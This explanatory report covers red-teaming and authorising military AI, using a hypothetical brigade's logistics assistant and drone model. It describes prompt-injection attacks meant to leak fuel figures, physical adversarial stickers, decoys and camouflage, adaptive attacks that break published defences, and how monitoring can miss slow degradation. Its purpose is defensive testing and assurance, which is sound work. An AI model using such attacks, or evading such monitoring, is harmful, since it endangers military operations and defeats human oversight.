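Validating a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves under attack, according to the defence white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026). It recommends *search-based testing*, in which a program searches simulated situations for ones that make the system fail. A simulator can try thousands of sun angles or satellite navigation faults for less than the price of a day's flying. But the white paper lists the conditions an enemy would create, namely jamming, false signals and the loss of sensors, as next steps for the method.

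### Planning the attack

A red team should show what works for the defenders as well as what a successful attack can do, according to the NIST definition in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The brigade needs to settle several things before it gives a team permission to attack.

The team's objective should come from the list of losses, for example "get the brigade's fuel figures into a mailbox outside the headquarters within five days". If the team succeeds, the brigade knows of a complete route that works. A team told to "find weaknesses in the assistant" will return a long list of faults, most of them harmless.

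Testers next decide what access to assume the attacker has. They call it *white-box* when he has the model's weights, *black-box* when he can only send inputs and see outputs, and *grey-box* when he has something in between. The brigade's case fits none of these neatly. Anyone can download the model on which its new assistant is based, but nobody outside the secret network can send the assistant a question. A fair test could therefore start by giving the attacker a copy of the published model and a website, but no account.

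Without an account, the team might spend the whole week failing to get past the inspection device, and the brigade would learn nothing about what is behind it. If the team is still stuck on the third day, the exercise controller should give it a contractor's login. The report must state that the controller provided the login, so that readers don't think the team stole it.

The rules keep the test from causing the harm it is meant to prevent. The team should try to extract invented stock figures, with a different set in each place the assistant could find them, so that a leaked figure shows where it leaked from. The haulage firm hasn't agreed to an attack on its email, so the engineers build a stand-in mailbox. No real convoy may depend on a draft that the team has touched. The controller must be able to stop everything at once, and must always know what the team is doing to recognise a real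 intruder. If the team uses its own AI agents, they need a closed network that shares no infrastructure with other systems, unlike the one in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

The measures should describe the mission: when each battalion received its fuel, whether the figures left the headquarters, and how long it took someone to notice. Convoys also run late on quiet nights, so the brigade needs some nights without an attack for comparison. Suppose nine of ten convoys arrive on time on the quiet nights and six of ten on the nights with an attack. If the attack made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still turn up about 15% of the time. An exercise of this size is good for showing that an attack can work and how people respond to it, but not for estimating how often the attack would work.

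When the brigade books the first test, it should also book time to retest the system after repairs, because everybody will be busy by then. In the retest, the team repeats the attack that worked, then tries new ones with full knowledge of the repair. Staff should also rerun the assistant's ordinary tasks, because a repair can make it worse at them, as the PIGuard filter did.

### SABER

Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is the best-documented attempt to build a red team for AI on the battlefield. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, opened the programme to proposals in March 2025. According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, the operational security risks of AI battlefield systems "remain largely unknown" because nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks on AI in operational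 settings.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory results don't settle whether attacks would work in the field. Researchers usually have the model's weights and complete control over its input. A real attacker has to obtain the weights, and a pattern printed to fool the model has to work outdoors from changing angles, in glare and in rain. DARPA's claim concerns only attacks on the AI, and the Pentagon has well-established tests for ordinary cyber security. DARPA was also justifying a new programme, and its account of public research doesn't rule out that another government, or people in a classified programme, know more.

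Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model". Bastian (2025), *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a slide deck he presented to potential contractors, marks eight places to attack a drone's AI, including the ground shown in its training images, the sensors, the data links, the training database and the model itself. The red team is supposed to combine physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare such as jamming.

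DARPA planned two exercises, each on a type of machine that already exists:

| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Self-driving off-road vehicle | Small helicopter-type drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) | Cameras, possibly thermal cameras |
| The red team tries to reduce | Average speed towards a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |
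| Planned location | Seattle area | West Point, New York |

The ground vehicle appears to use software from RACER, another DARPA programme. A bidder's question in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) mentions that software, and DARPA didn't correct the bidder. RACER's software can drive any suitably equipped vehicle across rough country without satellite navigation or a prepared map, and had its final tests in late 2025 (Daigle, *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*, 2026). If the vehicle does use it, jamming satellite navigation might achieve little, and the red team would have to mislead several other sensors at once.

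Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. It receives no passwords, planted backdoors or model weights beforehand. DARPA told bidders that it would vary the red team's access from white-box through grey-box and black-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means that the attacker can't query the model. A comparison of attacks across these levels could be one of the programme's most useful results. If attacks work nearly as well without the weights, guarding the weights file gives less protection than many people assume.

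DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money the attack took, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that reflect the setting. Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An elaborate attack slows it to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6. With T at 0.5 and C at 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.5, and R, its reciprocal, is 2.0. A quick, cheap attack slows the vehicle only to 18 km/h, so P is 0.9. With T and C both at 0.05, the weighted sum is 0.475, and R is about 2.1.

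With these invented weights, the attack that barely slows the vehicle gets the better score. That ranking may suit a planner who wants to know what an enemy with few resources would try, but it is misleading for the officer waiting for the vehicle. DARPA designed the formula to map the trade-offs, so a commander should ask for P separately.

SABER aims to raise R above the baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in its three later experiments, so it succeeds if the attackers get better. The vehicles' developers will get feedback, but making the vehicles more robust is outside SABER's scope, so an army that wants the faults repaired has to pay for that separately. The scope also excludes language models and attacks that bypass the AI, such as seizing the steering directly. A SABER-style exercise would therefore give the brigade some information about its drone model, but it would not test the assistant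 or check whether a technician could steal a password and copy the fuel records.

By late 2026 neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published any results. DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in November 2025, but BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract dates from 1 February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month (Military Aerospace, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests (Kitware, 2026).

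Counting 24 months from the BAE contract, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027. On that schedule, the first experiments would already have taken place. The public may never see the details, because much of the work is classified and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

### How laboratory attacks fare in the field

For now, some of the most careful field evidence comes from civilian cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published methods for hiding road signs from a car's camera work on cars on sale to the public. The methods use printed stickers designed with academic AI models. The team tested them on four car models from best-selling US brands, using stop signs and 25 mph signs, in 30 combinations of sign, method, academic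 model and car.

In 28 of the 30 combinations the attack never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. On the academic models, the team's versions of the attacks did about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies don't seem to explain the gap.

Wang and colleagues think that one major cause is a memory in the cars' software. Once the car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. To hide a sign, the sticker must therefore work at every moment when the car could recognise it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. If an attack works at any given moment with probability *p*, and there are *n* independent moments, the chances are

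hiding: *p*ⁿ  faking: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.9 and ten moments, hiding succeeds 35% of the time and faking practically always succeeds. When the researchers applied this reasoning to earlier attacks that had claimed success rates of roughly 50% to 90%, some rates fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there. It reports 97% success in tests where two commercial vehicles were driven past the fake signs ten times in each scenario. All the tests took place on one sunny afternoon, so they provide little evidence about rain or dusk. The number of runs was also small. Even ten successes in ten runs would show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate in that scenario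 was above 74%.

The brigade's drone faces both problems, because an enemy may want to hide real trucks or plant decoys. Its software doesn't have to remember the way a car's does, and the rule it uses changes which attack is easier. Suppose the drone takes ten pictures of each place. In each picture, a decoy fools the model with probability 0.3, and camouflage hides a real truck with probability 0.9.

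| Rule for reporting a truck | Decoy gets reported | Camouflaged truck stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One detection in ten is enough | 97% | 35% |
| At least five in ten | 15% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that the pictures fail independently. Pictures taken a second apart don't, so the real differences would be smaller, but in the same direction. A test of the model alone would give the same 0.3 and 0.9 under either rule, so it wouldn't show that the rule determines which attack works.

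The car experiments show that an attack's laboratory success rate is a poor predictor of its success in the field and can be too high or too low. One of the two attacks that worked on a commercial car worked every time, although its inventors had reported a success rate below 20% when they transferred it to unfamiliar models. Laboratory results are therefore not always the upper bound that DARPA treats them as. The average success rate of 6.67% isn't reassuring either, since an enemy who obtains the same equipment can try all 30 combinations and use the two that work. The experiments didn't test thermal cameras, radar or military vehicles, so the brigade still has to fly its own drone over its own decoys.

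### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose the red team sends the assistant 300 hostile documents, and it follows none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a clean result becomes implausible, usually meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

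The testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. They can approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Upper bound after no successes | Upper bound after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

With a bound of 1%, the daily chance of a successful attack could still be the 39% calculated earlier. The last column shows the effect of a single success. A team that repairs the fault and then reports "no successes" from the original 300 attempts is leaving out that success. It needs to run a new set of attempts on the repaired system.

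The attempts also have to be different. If the team wrote ten hostile texts and sent each one 30 times, and each text either always works or never does, the test gives only ten independent results, and the bound is about 26%.

Even 300 different texts support the 1% figure only for attacks like the ones tried. The calculation treats the attempts as a random sample of what the assistant will meet, but an enemy studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including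 those where a fixed set of known attacks had never worked.

Nasr and colleagues' results don't predict the brigade's losses. They gave themselves ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. They also tested defences one at a time, without the permission limits and approvals that would surround the brigade's model. But their results do undermine a supplier's claim that a filter stopped 300 out of 300 attacks from a public list.

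NIST similarly says that benchmarks need to keep changing because real adversaries tailor their techniques to the target. It sees competitions among human attackers as a way to narrow the gap between benchmarks and real attacks. The brigade can address this problem in its own tests by reporting who attacked as well as how often. "No successes in 300 attempts" is much less informative than "four people who knew how the filter worked and had a copy of the model spent five days attacking and failed".

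### The test manual, the testers and the ranges

The Pentagon's rules for this kind of testing are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which its operational test office issued in December 2024. The manual covers the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing means trying equipment in conditions close to those of real use. Meeting any requirement for such tests depends on having people who can carry them out.

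Three months later, Bastian told contractors that the Pentagon lacked the means for this kind of testing. Its cyber security testing has six phases. Testers first work out the requirements and the attack surface, then look for weaknesses with the owner's cooperation, and in the last phase they act as the enemy. For AI, his slides show only rough versions of the first three phases, and the search for weaknesses covers only isolated parts. According to the slides, the department also had no range where a team could combine physical, network and software attacks on a system, and no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying and accrediting AI red teams.

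SABER's sites near Seattle and West Point fill part of that gap for a few weeks, but they aren't a permanent range. DARPA named the Pentagon's operational test office and Cyber Command among the organisations meant to take over the results, which won't be complete before late 2027 even if the work stays on schedule. The price is also unclear. BAE's award repays the company's costs instead of setting a fixed price, partly because, according to the award notice, little or no past data exist for estimating the effort.

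Qualified testers are also scarce. Participants in the SABER exercises need at least a secret clearance and have to work on site. Few people meet those requirements and are also skilled at attacking models, and a unit can't open its secret network to 500 volunteers from an online competition. The brigade can partly solve this problem by dividing the work. Outsiders without clearances can attack a copy of the assistant that runs on an ordinary network, with the published model, invented stock figures and no mention of the real unit. The few cleared testers then bring the best of those attacks to the headquarters and spend their week on what the copy leaves out, such as the gateway, the radio links and the people.

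### Whether red teams can show that a system is safe

A red team can find faults but can't prove that none remain, because its time and ideas are limited and the assistant may change soon after the test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which questions how people compare attack success rates, notes that several researchers consider red teaming inherently limited. It cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as qualitative work that can lead to automated measurement. On that view, a commander who hears that system A resisted 99% of attacks and system B resisted 95% can't tell which is safer unless the same people tried the same attacks on both and counted successes the same way.

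Because of these limits, "passed its red team test" should not be treated as a certificate. The tests are still useful. A successful attack proves that a route exists, and the brigade can close it. A failed attack gives an estimate of the effort needed to break in, which also matters to an enemy who must choose between targets. If the first team reached the mailbox in two days and a better-informed team failed for three weeks after the repairs, the system has become harder to attack.

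The brigade also doesn't have to rely on red teams where it can check every case. The tanker form allows only 1,400 different messages, so a program can submit all of them in a few minutes, along with thousands that the form should refuse. An engineer can read the list of actions the assistant's account can take and confirm that changing stock records isn't on it. These checks come close to the proof that the critics want, as long as the software enforces the limits correctly. The red team can then work on what nobody can list in advance, such as a false but believable summary, or a hurried supply clerk who retypes the message into an email.

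## Deciding whether the system may operate

The brigade now has a map of its system, a model file that matches the contractor's fingerprint, a tanker form that allows only 1,400 messages and a red team's account of which attacks worked. It still needs the authorising official's permission to switch the assistant on. That official usually works far from the command post and relies on the evidence the brigade sends. DoD's July 2025 AI cybersecurity guide describes how the evidence should reach the official.

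### Two reviews and one package

The servers and the model go through separate reviews at the same time. The servers, with their operating systems, accounts and network connections, go through the *Risk Management Framework*, the department's procedure for all its systems. Staff record what the system is for and what information it will hold, then rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. They choose protective measures that match those ratings from a standard catalogue and install them. An assessor checks the measures, the official decides, and the brigade keeps checking the measures for as long as the system runs.

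The model goes through the shorter Assess Only review. Reviewers collect the model's origin and training history, its software bill of materials, scan and test results, a record of changes, and checks that nobody has altered the file. They add this to the servers' security package, so one official judges both the model and the servers.

Reviewing the model separately from its hosting means that if the division wants the same model on its own servers, it can reuse the evidence about the model and examine only the new hosting. The two reviews also affect each other. When a scan finds a serious flaw in the servers, administrators repair it, and the data scientists then have to retest the model in case the repair changed how it runs.

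DoD acknowledges that the amount of evidence needed varies by system, and it tells developers to ask the official in advance what they must show at each stage of the review. The brigade should ask before the red team starts. If everyone agrees beforehand that the assistant may follow instructions in at most one of 300 different hostile documents, nobody can move the limit after seeing the result.

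A shared package doesn't guarantee that anyone checks how its parts combine. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an unsafe robot can pass several separate reviews. The security testers look for familiar software flaws and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, but neither checks whether a doctored image could make the robot swerve.

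### Servers, clouds, weapons and small devices

The model goes through Assess Only wherever it runs, but what the official authorises varies.

| Where the model runs | What the official authorises | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's own servers | The servers, after the full process | The standard catalogue of controls |
| A cloud service | The unit's use of the cloud | The department's cloud security requirements |
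| A weapon or autonomous vehicle | The whole weapon system, after the full process | Requirements for control systems, and the directive on autonomy in weapons |
| A small device at the edge | The device, if it has its own package, or else the system whose package includes it | The model's evidence goes into the same package |

Approvals for cloud services build on one another. A company that has passed FedRAMP, the civilian government's cloud security scheme, may hold the department's public information, but it needs extra controls to hold controlled unclassified information. The Defense Information Systems Agency can then grant the company's service a *provisional authorisation*, which the unit's own official uses as the basis for an ATO. The provisional authorisation covers only that service, so somebody still has to judge what the unit runs on it.

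The last row of the table matters for the brigade's drone. If the drone has its own security package, the evidence about its recognition model goes there, and the drone appears in the assistant's package only as an outside connection that delivers a line of text. Two officials could then each approve one package without either seeing the path from a plywood decoy to a drafted request. The agreement that covers the connection is the natural place to describe that path and to state who must notify whom when the recognition model changes.

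Army units also have to repeat some of the work. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that approval on the Army's main office network doesn't carry over to the field, so each setting needs its own assessment. This delays units, but it seems justified because a server in the field faces dangers that one in an office doesn't.

### Approval with conditions

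If the brigade can't fix a serious flaw before it needs the system, the official can refuse approval, or can approve the system and justify the decision in a *plan of action and milestones*, which lists the known weaknesses and tracks them until they are resolved. If the brigade has skipped steps or lacks evidence, DoD requires a limited approval, called an *ATO with conditions*.

The guide also forbids skipping steps. This is compatible with the other rule, which applies when someone has skipped a step anyway. But a programme manager under pressure may notice that a system can still get permission to operate after a skipped step, with some extra paperwork.

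How much a conditional approval protects depends on how the official words it. For the brigade, it might read:

- The assistant may draft requests but not send any for 90 days.
- Its account may read only fuel and vehicle records.
- News reaches the secret network only through the short form with fixed fields.
- The contractor hands over its fine-tuning examples within 30 days, or the approval ends.

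Software can enforce the first three, and anyone can tell whether the fourth has happened. "Staff will treat news items with caution" would be useless because nobody could tell whether the brigade had complied.

By day 90 the headquarters will depend on the assistant, and refusing to renew the approval would take away something people use every night. The official should therefore write down at the start which findings would end it.

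### What the guide leaves out

DoD calls the guide tailoring advice and lets each part of the department apply the underlying policy in its own way and set its own tolerance for risk, so two brigades could follow the guide and accept quite different levels of risk. The guide's security requirements have since become binding in one area. Under the software instruction that took effect in September 2026, teams writing proprietary software may use only AI tools that meet those requirements and have formal approval, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

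The guide leaves out zero trust because zero trust protects data whether or not AI is involved. That's true, but the guide therefore omits the measure that would do most to limit a hijacked assistant, which is making the database check every query against the current task. An assessor who works only from the guide may never ask about this check.

Systems already in use are assessed against the guide only at their annual reviews, and reviewers choose how much of it to apply. Applying all of it to every system at once would have overwhelmed the few people able to do the work. But the systems not assessed against the new questions are ones that troops already rely on.

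### When an attack looks like poor performance

According to DoD, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. This is because authorising officials judge security risk and usually can't tell whether a drone model recognises trucks well enough for a particular valley, whereas the commander can.

Some attacks on AI produce no symptom except worse performance. Suppose the enemy learns which tarpaulin pattern hides a truck, and over two weeks the share of real trucks that the drone model recognises falls from 90% to 70%. Nobody has stolen a password and the logs look normal, so the brigade's security staff have nothing to investigate. The contractor suspects mud and low autumn light, while the intelligence officer concludes that the enemy has moved some trucks away. Either explanation could be right, but none of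 these people is responsible for finding the cause.

DoD wants monitoring to detect when a model departs from its trained behaviour, but the guide doesn't specify how often to check or how much decline to tolerate. DoD expects the department's AI office and the system's owners to decide both.

GAO asked officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects about its principles for responsible AI, which include monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, and GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

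The brigade can decide in advance how large a decline to treat as a possible attack, and who is responsible for doing so. Suppose that patrols find 50 trucks a week in places the drone has also filmed, and that the model normally recognises 45 of them. The rule could be that if the model recognises fewer than 40, the signals officer treats the decline as a possible attack until somebody shows another cause. If the model's errors on different trucks are independent, this rule raises a false alarm in about 1% of normal weeks, or once every two years. If the recognition rate falls to 70%, the rule detects the fall in the first week about 92% of the time. In practice, when the model misses trucks in a muddy column of ten, it will miss them all together, so false alarms will be more common. The rule also depends on patrols finding the trucks, and an enemy who hides them from the drone is probably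 trying to hide them from patrols too.

### An assurance case for the assistant

One way to avoid leaving questions that no reviewer examines is to write down the reasons to believe that the whole system is acceptable. Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's applied physics laboratory, define an *assurance case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. The *claim* is a statement that the people responsible need to be confident in. The *argument* is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

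They give every AI system the same top-level claim: within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The claim allows for acceptable risks because no system is free of risk. For the brigade, the scope is one command post on the secret network, with the permissions on the assistant's list, and the intended outcomes are an informed commander and supplied battalions. The engineers break the claim down into smaller claims that somebody can check. All the evidence below is invented.

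| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text can't make the assistant send out the stock list | Only the tanker form leaves the network, and it has no room for a list | A program tried all 1,400 permitted messages and 5,000 forbidden ones, and the gateway refused all the forbidden ones | Holds, though one fuel figure could still get out |
| No fuel convoy leaves on the assistant's word alone | Software holds each order unless a drone has checked the road that night or an officer approves | It held all 40 trial orders that had neither | Holds |
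| The officer stops at least nine in ten corrupted tanker requests | She reads each one with its sources beside it | She caught 18 of 20 planted drafts | Fails |
| The commander never goes 12 hours without a usable summary | Staff can write one by hand if the assistant stops | A timed drill took five hours | Holds |

The third claim fails because a score of 18 out of 20, though exactly 90%, is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 68%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the brigade would need 29 planted drafts without a miss, or 46 with one miss. At two a week, 29 drafts would take more than 14 weeks. A folder of test reports would have listed "officer detection rate: 90%", and the official would probably have read that as a pass.

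The case also shows how much the failure matters. A corrupted tanker request that she misses can't leak the stock list, because the first claim doesn't depend on her, but it could send hired tankers to the wrong crossroads and leave a battalion without fuel. Instead of waiting 14 weeks, the brigade can have software compare each pick-up point with the battalion's last reported position, and lower the claim about the officer to something the evidence supports, such as two in three. The official can approve the system on that basis and require more planted drafts as a condition.

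A weakness of assurance cases is that the people who want the approval usually write them. A case can fail only on the claims it contains, and this one omits the possibility that the contractor's technician steals the password to the assistant's account. The engineers found that to be one of the two most likely attack paths. The brigade should give the draft to the red team and ask which claims are missing.

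Approvers also disagree about what counts as good evidence. Courtney points out that each service sets its own rules for sample sizes, statistical methods and hostile test scenarios. If the Air Force certified an AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers wouldn't have to accept or even read the Air Force's case. Different uses need different cases, but he sees no good reason for different standards of proof at the same level of risk.

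### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's leaders have decided that this process takes too long. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) listed ATOs and testing among the areas where it must "eliminate blockers". Hegseth, who signed the memo, ordered a monthly *Barrier Removal Board* with authority to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He told the AI office to speed up *reciprocity*, in which one organisation relies on another's approval, and he wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The unclassified text also requires programme leaders to report measures of speed, use and effect on missions every month, but none of security. This gives them a reason to put security second.

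The complaint behind the memo is fair. Courtney reports that an ATO routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. In four months without the assistant, the brigade's staff, who are already short of sleep, would write about 480 summaries by hand. If each summary took the four to five person-hours that Transportation Command's staff spent on a similar daily report, the total would be about 1,900 to 2,400 hours. Whether a faster process would be worse depends on how much of those months goes into testing and how much into waiting for a signature.

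The board doesn't answer that question. Courtney calls it reactive because it deals with obstacles one at a time, after a project has hit them. He would prefer a standing approval route with several tiers of certification. Under such a scheme, a tool in the brigade that only tidies the formatting of reports could be approved in days, while the assistant with its database account would still face the full set of questions.

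Three weeks before the memo, Congress had moved partly in the other direction. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must deal with prompt injection, tampering, data leakage, model theft and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. A separate report on current practice was due by 31 August. That report must cover, among other things, the use of unauthorised AI software, which WIRED's sources later alleged was happening on NIPRNet.

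Section 1521 of the same act also calls for mandatory timelines to speed up authorising officials who handle cloud-hosted systems (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Section 1533 sets up a team to write common standards for assessing models, which would let one service trust another's assessments. President Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security also includes both adoption and assurance among its four pillars (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026).

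The board can't waive section 1512 itself, so the department must have a policy. But Congress left the detailed rules to the department, and a lawyer could argue that the board can waive an individual rule, such as a test for prompt injection before each release, because the department and not the statute requires it. Neither text settles this. A careful official would ask for any waiver in writing and keep it in the system's security package, so that the next official can see which check the brigade skipped.

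#### Whether the department delivered

By late November 2026, neither the section 1512 policy nor the report appeared to be public. About three weeks before the report's deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still to come. The department may still have met both deadlines, because the report goes to the two armed services committees and nothing in the section requires the department to publish it. But the brigade hasn't seen the policy, so the July 2025 guide remains the most detailed AI security advice its engineers can use.

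#### The next defence act

The act for fiscal year 2027 may add to these duties, but it has no final text yet. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's. The war with Iran largely determined both votes (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). On 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint version (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to do so together with the defence spending bill (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

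The drafts of the FY2027 NDAA reflect the same disagreement over speed. The House Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee's text that includes both a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Either provision could have changed before the full House voted. The Senate's version relies more on reporting duties and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would require the department to set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors and write voluntary guidance for them (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

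Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, so someone may soon ask publicly what happened to the section 1512 report.

### Continuous authorisation

The department had offered its own answer to the dispute before the memo, when it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025 (Department of War, 2025). The announcement criticized the existing framework for relying on static checklists, manual work and "snapshot in time" assessments. The construct's five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes into use, and dashboards show its condition in real time. The construct's ten principles include reusing assessments across systems, testing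 against realistic threats and a "constant ATO posture".

That last phrase builds on *continuous authorisation*, in which an organisation keeps its approval by continually showing that its controls work, instead of preparing a new approval package every few years. DoD says continuous authorisation requires three abilities, including continuous monitoring and active defence against attackers.

In principle, this approach serves both sides of the dispute. Software can check every night that the servers have their patches, that only approved accounts exist and that the gateway still refuses unknown addresses, so people can spend their time on what it can't check. The approach also suits AI better than a certificate, because the contractor may replace the model several times during a single approval period.

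The dashboard's automated checks would flag an unpatched server in the command post, but not a summary that wrongly calls a bridge open. The dashboard could be green while the brigade has a false picture of the roads, unless the brigade adds measures like the weekly truck count. According to the guide, the department still had to define what an AI system must do to earn continuous authorisation. The 2025 announcement gives no schedule and no way to tell whether the construct has made systems safer.

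### The British approach, and systems that allies share

In 2023 the UK Ministry of Defence began to replace *accreditation*, the nearest British equivalent of an ATO, with a policy called Secure by Design. Under accreditation, a specialist outside the project judged whether the system was secure enough. The new policy makes the senior person responsible for delivering a project also accountable for its cyber risk, from the first design until the system is retired.

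In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The ministry uses Joint Service Publications (JSPs) to issue rules for all its forces. JSP 936 is a directive, whereas the American guide is advice. It covers ethics, law, safety and security together, and requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI.

A British brigade with the same assistant would have a clearer answer to the question about tarpaulins, because one person would be responsible for both the drone model's accuracy and its security and couldn't pass the decline to another department. But that person would be less independent, since they want the project to succeed and will be tempted to call a failed claim acceptable. The American official has less to lose by refusing. Chiulli's job, for example, didn't depend on delivering the Army's NGC2 prototype,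 the subject of Chiulli's memo. The British officer for responsible AI may provide some of that independence, if the project leader has to listen.

When allies connect their systems, one country's decision to let its system operate doesn't bind the others. Under NATO's Federated Mission Networking scheme, members that join their networks for an operation each provide and look after their own part, and agree to common instructions for joining. This works reasonably well for email and maps, but it is harder with an AI component, because one country's data can change what another country's officers read.

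Suppose a British battalion joins the American brigade and sends its fuel reports to the assistant. The British would want to know who can read those reports, whether the contractor may train on them and what happens if the model repeats a British figure in a summary that goes to a third country. The American approval doesn't answer those questions, because the official wasn't asked to accept risk on Britain's behalf. The brigade could share its assurance case, which is easier to follow than a security package and shows which claim failed. But its contract may stop it from showing the supplier's test results to a foreign army. The brigade should check for that restriction while the lawyers are drafting the contract.

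## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the system in service

The evidence in the security package describes the system as the testers found it. After the authorising official approves the assistant and the brigade starts using it, the enemy tries new tricks, the contractor sends updates, clerks find new uses for the summaries and the roads turn to mud. The brigade has to notice when the evidence no longer fits the system, and it needs a way to keep working while it finds out why.

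### What to watch

DoD requires monitoring, but an authorising official may accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored if there is a documented justification. That could be reasonable for a program that only tidies report formatting, but it would be hard to justify for an assistant that reads text from strangers and queries a secret database.

The signals section can record a month of ordinary running and then look for departures from it. The figures here are invented.

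| What the staff watch | An ordinary day | What should prompt a question |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 500 news items, 60 battalion reports, 40 drone detections | One website supplies half the bridge reports, or a battalion goes quiet |
| Outputs | The officer changes or rejects one draft in 20 | She rejects one in five, or the software refuses an action that isn't on the assistant's list |
| Staff questions | Mostly about the asker's own unit | One account asks 40 versions of "which battalion can't move?" |
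| Accounts | 400 database queries, all from the assistant's server | A query from any other machine |
| Network | Traffic to the three approved destinations | An attempt to reach a fourth |

The last two rows are the easiest to monitor because they have fixed limits, so violations should be rare and the staff can look into each one. The outputs are the hardest because no fixed limit would expose a false summary. A clerk could trace two claims from each summary to their sources. With four summaries a day and one claim in 50 false, the clerk would find about one false claim a week.

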